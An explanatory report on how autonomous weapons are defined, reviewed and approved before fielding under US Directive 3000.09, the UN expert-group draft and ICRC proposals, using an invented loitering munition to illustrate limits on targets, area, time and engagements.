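# Setting and Assessing the Limits of Autonomous Weapons Before Fielding

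## What an autonomous weapon is and what it means to limit one

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship can be autonomous, and so can a drone that searches an area for a vehicle to strike, but a remotely piloted drone whose operator chooses every target is not. Some autonomous weapons use artificial intelligence and others do not, because the definition depends on what the weapon does. In every case, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained, whoever activates the weapon may be unable to tell in advance which object it will hit, when and where.

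Before fielding such a weapon, an armed force must therefore decide much of what a soldier would otherwise decide at the moment of firing. It must decide what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and find out how reliably the weapon distinguishes those targets from everything else it will encounter.

### The steps of an engagement

An attack has four steps. The first is detection, in which a sensor registers something that stands out from the background. Identification assigns that object to a class, such as tank, truck or radar. Selection is the decision to attack that particular object. In the attack itself, the weapon fires at the object or flies into it. An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target, from selection to effect.

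Software can take over any of the four steps, and it already performs three of them in many weapons that are not called autonomous. US forces' use of these weapons is governed by the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon may track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, time the shot and home in on the target, and still count as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, an August 2026 analysis from West Point, selection separates autonomous weapons from decision-support software, which informs a human choice, and from munitions that only deliver force against a target a human has already chosen.

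In practice the second and third steps can merge. If a weapon is allowed to strike any missile launcher in an area, classifying an object as a launcher is almost the same as selecting it, so if the weapon mistakes something else for a launcher, it attacks the wrong object.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of target or a model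 of tank. The sophistication of the software does not affect the classification. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US government paper for UN talks, explains that the important issues arise because people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, however simple or complex its reasoning.

The UN talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A system can still meet this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target.

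Delegates reworked this passage in the last week of the talks, before adopting their report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair put several understandings on record, which appear in an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. Under these understandings, the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterization, so a system's design purpose and primary function do not count. A system falls outside the characterization if the personnel behind the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets, but is still covered if they have named only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack. To illustrate the difference, Norway's delegate had said a few days earlier, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that a convoy of enemy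 tanks moving down a given road is one group, while three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not.

The text is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quoted a campaigner who thought it had been badly weakened in the final hours. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not settle its legal nature.

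The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, has since 2021 described autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) backed the expert group's draft as a "workable and principled definition". The ICRC proposed a ban on weapons that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose "target profile" (the stored description that sensor readings must match) represents a person. That wording fits landmines as well as drones, whereas US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes mines.

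### A missile, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

Whether a guided missile counts as autonomous depends largely on how it is used. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement by the US delegation to the expert group, describes a missile that can recognise and engage tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and engage whatever tanks it finds there. The US Department of Defense also classes a "fire and forget" missile that locks on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that procedures maximise the likelihood that only the selected target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on.

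The expert group's exclusion for targets that personnel have determined also excludes the missile fired at a chosen tank. A missile with both modes is harder to classify under the UN text, because its technical capacity brings it within the characterization but the operator's choice of a particular tank excludes it.

A ship's close-in defence gun uses radar to aim rapid fire at incoming missiles in the last seconds of their flight. No operator can pick targets at that speed, though one can switch the gun off. In US terms it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 exempts such weapons from its senior review when they defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. The word "lethal" made the gun harder for the UN group to classify, since a gun that destroys missiles may kill nobody. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that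 insisted on keeping the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In the United Nations debate of 1 September, Belgium's delegate objected that a reference to lethal force could exclude weapons with no inherently lethal capability. The December draft had already provided that use against objects alone does not exclude a system, and the chair's capability reading supports the same conclusion, so the gun most likely falls within the definition. The ICRC's proposed bans would not cover it, because missiles are military objects by nature.

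Loitering munitions are the hardest weapons to classify from outside. They fly over an area until they have a target, then destroy themselves by diving into it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay by Noah Tan in Just Security, discusses several examples. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous by the US definition. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator, but its manufacturer rejects that account. Inspecting the hardware would not resolve the disagreement, because it concerns what the users let the weapon do.

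### Authority and capability

An autonomous weapon can be limited in its authority and in its capability. Limits of authority state which targets the weapon may attack without further human approval, how many, where, for how long, and under what human supervision. Limits of capability state the tasks and conditions in which tests have shown that the weapon performs to a stated standard, and those in which they have not. This sense of "capability" is stricter than the UN chair's "capable of", which requires only that a machine can do a task at all. For example, a munition that can pick out a vehicle in fog may still pick the wrong one half the time.

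A weapon may be allowed to do less than it technically can. Altius, a family of drones from the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator must still make the final decision on each strike.

The same essay describes a hypothetical case in which a weapon goes beyond what its commander approved. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and the drones begin to search for single tanks. The drones may be able to find and destroy them, but the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. The United Nations delegates argued over the same gap between approval and attack. Norway wanted a human's choice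 of target to count only if it also covered the circumstances of the engagement. Israel, which objected to a proposed reference to the moment of engagement, held that the critical judgement is complete once a human has determined the target. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the exact circumstances in advance, only anticipate them.

A weapon can operate within its authority and still strike the wrong target because it lacks the capability to tell whether the target is still military. Suppose a commander permits a weapon to strike buses of a certain type because the enemy is moving troops in them, and one bus then returns to civilian service. The weapon strikes that bus within the permitted area and time, and the bus is of the permitted type. The commander's mistake was to grant a permission that depended on who was aboard, which a sensor that registers shape and heat could not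 establish. The ICRC uses the example of a bus that returns to civilian use to argue for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status does not change with their passengers.

Such cases lead to the governing rule that a weapon's authority should not go beyond its demonstrated capability. A weapon may be permitted to do less than tests have shown it can do, though this makes it less useful militarily. It cannot yet be trusted in conditions that nobody has tested. US policy points in this direction. The US Department of Defense requires commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. It does not demand perfection, and states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging a target. International support for the rule has weakened,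 since the final UN report dropped the draft's references to predictability and reliability, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) noted.

The law of armed conflict places external limits on authority through three duties. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. The GGE on LAWS draft is explicit that all three duties bind states and people, not machines, so whoever sets a weapon's limits must set them so that the people using it can meet these duties.

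### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

The weapons discussed so far carry their own sensors and software, but command software elsewhere may choose the target instead. Such software can already merge reports from many sensors and assign targets to drones or guns. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this software is an autonomous weapon in its own right. They start from the US definition, which depends on the human's role in targeting, whatever the system is made of. People nevertheless apply it to the drone or munition. Bondar and Mande expect command software to select and engage targets without an operator soon, and a definition limited to munitions would then leave that software outside the rules on testing and accountability. They would extend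 the term to "any agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits inside a munition or directs one from a server.

Bondar and Mande's evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and a software system called Delta coordinates the Ukrainian ones. The evidence shows that such software has become central to the fighting, but not that it selects targets alone. CSIS itself reports that a strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides on the engagement. The proposal's scope is also inconsistent. Bondar and Mande add that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much wider than their definition and would include a program that only recommends targets. The US delegation had kept such cases separate in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020),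 which distinguished software that informs a decision from weapons that select targets the operator never specifically intended to strike.

Tan, writing in Just Security, would keep the existing categories but revise them. Tan asked the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, with the scattered tanks as the test case, and to decide where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions belong. Tan also accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. Both pieces responded to a White House order of 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The definitions above come from the directive's 2023 text.

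The two positions are closer than their titles suggest and differ mainly over the words "weapon system". The US Department of Defense exempts from the directive any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so targeting software on a separate server might escape review no matter how much of the target selection it does. Redefinition would close that gap, and so might a clarification. The UN group takes a third approach, describing an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components. In the United Nations debate, South Africa's delegate welcomed the phrase "operate together" as covering functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems. On that reading, software that assigns a target and a munition that strikes it with no human choice in between form one autonomous weapon, while software that advises a human who then selects the target does not. Treating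 the combination as one weapon is more useful for setting limits, because a cap on the munition's search area achieves little if other software can send the munition anywhere.

### The running example

The worked example is an invented loitering munition, and all its figures are illustrative. An operator assigns it an area to search for air-defence vehicles (those carrying anti-aircraft missiles or the radars that guide them), and it may strike one without further approval. In the base case, the area is 20 square kilometres, the search lasts 30 minutes, and the munition carries one warhead, so each flight can produce at most one engagement. The most likely error is an attack on a large civilian truck, because many missile launchers are mounted on heavy truck chassis and look much like ordinary trucks from above.

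The munition is autonomous under both the US definition and the UN chair's reading because "air-defence vehicles" is a class of target, not a particular formation. No outside software assigns its targets. Those targets are military by nature, and the ICRC considers that group the least risky. These facts do not establish how often the munition would mistake a truck for a launcher, and that rate may differ between open farmland and a road lined with freight depots. If testers had measured its errors only over farmland, a commander who moved the search area to the depots would be giving it authority that its demonstrated capability did not support, even if the size of the area, the time and the warhead stayed the same.

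## Which reviews a system must pass and who approves it

No international body licenses autonomous weapons, so each state decides which of its officials must approve a weapon and what evidence they need. In the United States, every new weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process, testing and a legal review. For certain autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires a senior review, in which high-ranking defence officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

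### Which weapons need the senior review

Some systems fall outside the directive altogether. The US Department of Defense excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. All other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must meet the directive's general requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review. Within that group, four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

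- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attack, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
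- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, which would include some forms of electronic jamming.

A sentry gun that selects human targets therefore needs the senior review even if an operator is watching it.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The US Congressional Research Service's summary, *Defense Primer* (2026), describes the review as covering semi-autonomous systems too.

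These exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt in one role and need approval in another. A ship's gun is exempt when used to shoot down incoming missiles, but not if the navy intends to use it on patrol to pick out and attack small boats. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exempt role without specific approval. The department's purchasing rules must require programmes to document each finding that an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

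### Who approves, and what they must verify

The US Department of Defense requires three officials to approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who takes the place of the research under secretary. Any one of the three can stop a weapon at either stage. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and joint staff officers supports them. It also advises the armed services, on request, on whether a weapon needs the review.

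For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when a project moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use through any purchasing route, including as a prototype. A service therefore needs the second approval even to send a small batch of prototypes to a war.

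The officials must verify different things at each approval:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within them, or else the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
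| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance in those conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
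| Operators | No separate item | Training and doctrine explain the weapon's limitations, and trained operators can readily understand its controls |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The fielding list leaves out time, area and risk to non-targets, but a weapon must still meet the limits on all three. The directive's general policy requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that every weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. The officials who approve fielding do not have to verify this as a separate item.

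The directive sets no numerical standard for any of these subjects. Testing must be adequate given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In practice, a programme must propose its own acceptable false-identification rate (the probability that the weapon will classify an object that is not a permitted target as one that is) and persuade three officials that the rate is low enough.

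"Appropriate" human judgment is just as open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. People must take part in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually, and they can make those decisions hours before it selects a target. This flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's gun that has seconds to react and a munition that searches for a target for half an hour. It also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to establish that an approved level of judgment was too low.

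### The example munition in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review, and the example munition needs it. No earlier approval covers the munition or a similar weapon. It is not semi-autonomous, because its operator names only a class of target. The defensive exemptions do not apply, because the munition flies out to search for a target. Its explosive warhead rules out the exemption for non-lethal force.

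Adding a video link and an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised but would not exempt it from review, because supervised weapons are exempt only in a defensive role. If the operator had to select each vehicle before the attack, the munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt. To qualify for that exemption, the army would have to give up the autonomous search mode entirely, since weapons with both modes need approval. The review would also apply if a software update had added autonomous search to a remotely piloted drone, because the directive covers modifications that make an existing weapon autonomous.

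At the first approval, the army would present a design and plans. It would explain how the munition stays within its area and 30-minute limit, and what it does if it can no longer determine its position. It would also describe how the software distinguishes missile launchers from heavy civilian trucks, and how testers will challenge the software with real trucks, decoys and jamming. At the second approval, the army would have to present test results.

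If the tests had covered only farmland, the officials could reasonably approve the munition for farmland alone. Using it later among freight depots would change its intended operating environment. Under the directive, a modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially". An approval that named farmland would clearly not cover the depots, but it would be arguable whether one for "operations over land" did.

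### Waivers for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. Even with a waiver, the department must test the weapon and review its legality. If the deputy secretary waived the review for the example munition, the army would still have to test it against trucks, but the three officials would not have to agree that the results were good enough.

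Congress has passed three provisions that keep it informed but do not let it block a weapon. The Congressional Research Service lists one in the 2026 defence act that requires notice of any waiver, and an earlier one that requires the department to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The third requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

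### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It also ordered an annual review of the directive because AI capabilities change quickly. The memorandum does not specify which parts should change, but it requires the new text to be consistent with a general policy whose two requirements are in tension: agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and must also ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing.

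In NSPM-11, the White House defines reliability as performance without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A weapon's statement of limits (the controlled document that records its authority and capability) can support a claim of reliability, but a claim of robustness in this sense needs evidence from beyond the conditions for which the weapon was designed. The memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to make material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This would help prevent a software update from changing a weapon unnoticed after its tests.

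Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to the defence secretary dated 12 June (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that a rapid update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States might also lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after an accident there, which gives adversaries a reason to cause accidents by manipulating weapons that the department has fielded in haste. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June on whether the department had studied this threat, how it would protect its own troops and local civilians, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

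Gallego was writing about an update that did not yet exist, so his letter is not evidence that the department has weakened the review. His point about manipulation is still persuasive, because the 2023 text requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and such tests would be hard to shorten without defeating their purpose.

Searches up to 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify the defence committees but not the public. The 2023 edition is the latest available for planning, and a programme about to seek approval should check the department's directives website for a newer one.

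A planned reorganisation could also change who submits weapons for review. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and is seeking purchasing powers for it. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. Although the directive applies to combatant commands in general, a new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list.

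### The Senate's draft law

A directive is internal policy, which the department can rewrite when it chooses. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a draft of the annual defence act that would put the existing review process into law, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would also add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

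The committee also tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Under its draft, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. A separate repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would not ban autonomous weapons, despite the title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The article described the measure as essentially banning lethal force by autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association noted that the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

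The supervision requirement could determine whether the example munition is approved. The 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised, so a munition that loses its data link on the way to the search area can still be approved. Under the committee's draft, approval would depend on whether the weapon must be supervised throughout its flight or only be built to allow supervision.

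The committee would make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association pointed out that the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both proposals, the office would have to meet stricter legal criteria with far less money.

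Much of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, though the committee did not necessarily adopt every detail. The bill would replace the 2023 directive's three approvers with the research under secretary alone, who would consult the vice chairman before fielding. Each verification would last three years, whereas approvals under the directive do not expire. Weapons that the department had exempted under the old process would eventually need review too, unless one of the bill's own exceptions applied.

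The U.S. Senate bill would exempt some weapons from rules that the directive still applies to them. A ship's gun that is exempt from senior review today, for example, must still meet the directive's general rules on human judgment and testing, but the bill would release it from both. The bill has a separate exception for weapons without continuous human monitoring. To grant it, the defence secretary would have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify the congressional defence committees. Any one of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The bill would also let the research under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review for a weapon deployed in a real conflict, which the directive's waiver does not allow.

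The House of Representatives' draft is looser. It would direct the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons (Nextgov, *Tech bills of the week*, 2026), which leaves the content of the new policies largely to the department. The House passed its version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

The act had not become law by 4 December 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, recorded that the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence act with a bill to keep the government open past 11 December. Thune thought the defence act could pass if it were attached to another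 bill. A day earlier, *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* (The Business Times) had reported that lawmakers were still discussing whether to include the defence act. Until the final text appears, a programme cannot assume that the committee's criteria will survive.

### Britain and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence organises its controls around AI. Its November 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers military uses of AI in general and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to oversee the responsible use of AI. If the example munition recognises launchers with a trained neural network, it would come under JSP 936. An older munition that homes in on radar signals by fixed rules might not, even though both are autonomous by the US definition. It would still go through Britain's ordinary safety and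 legal reviews.

Australia's 2019 working paper to the UN expert group describes a "System of Control" in which control over a weapon builds up in layers, from law and policy through design, testing and legal review to training, rules of engagement and the orders for a particular operation. Autonomous weapons pass through the same layers as other weapons. The layers extend to the moment of use, when a commander knows whether the search area contains freight depots. The US senior review has to anticipate such conditions months or years earlier. However, it requires the approval of three named office-holders, which makes it easier to establish afterwards who accepted the risk.

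### The UN talks and the dispute over a treaty

International rules could set minimum requirements for all these national systems, but governments have not agreed on any that are specific to autonomous weapons. The expert group's consensus report of September 2026 does not create an approval process. It went to the November Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had to decide what to do next.

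The expert group, which has a two-year mandate from the conference to develop an instrument, can also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for such negotiations. That majority cannot impose a treaty through the convention because the convention's members decide by consensus.

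The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, bans unpredictable ones, and restricts the rest. Supporters of a treaty can argue that national policy is a weak safeguard. In the United States, a president can order a new directive within 90 days, and a single official can waive the senior review. Other states may have no comparable review. A treaty would give states common minimum standards that no single government could rewrite.

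The US government does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automating how targets are identified and selected can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. A broad ban could therefore prohibit weapons that would spare lives. Those who consider existing law sufficient can add that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons for legality. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify, because inspecting a munition may not reveal whether its users let it choose its own targets.

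The accuracy argument is stronger against a total ban than against the ICRC's proposal, which would still permit many autonomous weapons. The argument is about what automated targeting can achieve, so it supports a particular weapon only if tests show that the weapon is more accurate in the conditions where it will be used. The claim that existing law is enough is strongest on commanders' duties, which are already binding. But those duties do not specify how many civilian trucks a munition may mistake for launchers in testing, or who must approve the result. A treaty might not specify this either, especially since the expert group dropped references to predictability and reliability from its draft.

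For now, a state could field the example munition with only its own approval. The munition's targets are military by nature, so the ICRC's proposal would probably restrict it rather than ban it, provided that it behaved predictably.

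## Setting the limits of authority: targets, area, time, number and human control

The officials who approve a weapon set the widest limits within which anyone may use it, and the commander of each mission chooses limits inside those. If the officials approve the example munition for searches of up to 20 square kilometres, a commander who knows that a town lies in the northern half of the area can reduce the search to 10, but cannot expand it to 30. Both must decide what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, whether civilians may be nearby, and when it needs fresh approval from a person.

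### What existing rules require

The bans and restrictions that the ICRC wants in a treaty date from its 2021 recommendations. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft lists similar restrictions, while the US Department of Defense has a general rule in Directive 3000.09.

| Limit | ICRC recommendations, 2021 | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | US Department of Defense directive, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
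| Target type | No people; restrict other targets, for example to objects that are military by nature | Limit the types of target; military objects only | No general restriction, but a substantially different target set needs a new senior review |
| Area | Limit the geographical scope | Limit the geographical scope; keep to a defined perimeter | Complete engagements within the area the commander intends |
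| Duration | Limit the duration | Limit the duration | Complete engagements within the time the commander intends |
| Number | Limit the scale of use | Limit the number of autonomous engagements | No separate rule |
| Civilians | Restrict the situations of use, for example to those without civilians or civilian objects | Use the perimeter and the military-objects rule to minimise likely harm | Account for the risk to non-targets in the design and the plan for use |
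| Human role | Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Context-appropriate human judgement and control; no significant change to mission parameters without a human | Appropriate levels of human judgment |

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within these limits must stop or seek an operator's input. The commander decides where the limits lie. A munition with a search area of 500 square kilometres could comply by turning back at the edge, though the reviewing officials might still reject so large an area. The expert group's draft directs states to limit area and duration, but its only provision for a weapon that reaches those limits is a general one on deactivation and self-destruction.

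Under the draft, states should use these limits to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The draft also prohibits any use in which those effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. A limit is therefore too loose if the commander cannot foresee what the weapon might do within it.

Delegates changed this text repeatedly before they adopted the final report in September 2026. By July the draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. In a statement to the meeting on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the paragraph that listed limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements. The United States and Russia then obtained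 further changes. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version applies only to the law of armed conflict and no longer covers the design and development of weapons. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later and said that it still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). According to a Lieber Institute analysis, the report does little more than restate existing law. Because the wording changed so late, a programme citing the group's limits should take them from the final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

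### Target type

"Air-defence vehicles" is too loose a target description for a weapon, because it arguably covers a pickup truck carrying soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles and a lorry bringing spare missiles to a launcher. A usable limit is a closed list that allows the munition to attack only named models of launch vehicles and radar vehicles. Anything that the software cannot match to the list is off limits by default, including supply trucks and people on foot.

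The target list needs two versions that agree. The commander and the lawyers need a military description, such as "mobile launchers for medium-range anti-aircraft missiles". The engineers need a target profile made of features the sensor can register, such as the vehicle's length, its number of axles and the shape of its launch tubes. If the profile is broader than the description, the munition will attack vehicles that nobody approved. A condition in the description that no sensor can register, such as "in use by the enemy", gives no protection unless a person checks it before launch.

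The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only targets that are military by nature. Under the law of armed conflict, an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use, as a bridge does when an army needs it to move tanks. It can then lose that status, as a bus does when it stops carrying troops and returns to civilian service. A missile launcher keeps its status wherever it goes, but it may belong to friendly forces. Two opposing armies that both inherited Soviet equipment can own the same type of launcher, so a target list that includes it protects friendly crews only if the weapon is also confined to an area with no friendly launchers.

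The choice of launcher models also affects how often the munition makes mistakes. Some launchers run on tracks and others on the chassis of heavy commercial trucks. If the army removed the truck-mounted models from the list, the munition would be far less likely to mistake a civilian truck for a target, but it would also miss many of the launchers it was bought to find. As a compromise, the army could approve tracked launchers everywhere and truck-mounted ones only in areas with little civilian traffic.

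### Area and duration

An area limit should apply to the target's position as well as the munition's. Otherwise, the munition could fly inside the boundary and then dive at a vehicle outside it. The boundary also needs a margin. Suppose the munition can misjudge a target's position by 50 metres and its fragments are dangerous up to 100 metres from the explosion. A target would then have to appear to be at least 150 metres inside any line beyond which the commander wants no harm. Hospitals, depots and camps inside the area need exclusion zones with the same margin.

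Time limits matter because the commander's information becomes less reliable as it ages. When an operator launches the example munition, someone has recently looked at the area and judged that it probably contains launchers and few civilians. A limit of "30 minutes" is incomplete unless it states when the 30 minutes begin. If they begin when the munition reaches the area, the approach flight does not count, and after a long flight the munition may be searching on the basis of reconnaissance that is two hours old. A safer rule lets the munition search for 30 minutes after it arrives but requires it to stop no later than 60 minutes after the last reconnaissance of the area. Both figures are illustrative, and the second should be shorter near a busy road than in empty farmland.

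The US rule requires engagements to be completed within the time limit, so the munition must not start a dive that it cannot finish in time. If a dive takes 20 seconds, the munition must start it at least 20 seconds before the limit.

### Number of engagements

The example munition's single warhead does not limit how many munitions a brigade may launch. The GGE on LAWS draft refers to the number of engagements that a system "can undertake autonomously". That number is one if the system is a single munition, but it could be 50 if the system is a launcher with 50 munitions controlled by shared software. The limit should therefore cover the whole mission and specify the person who can raise it.

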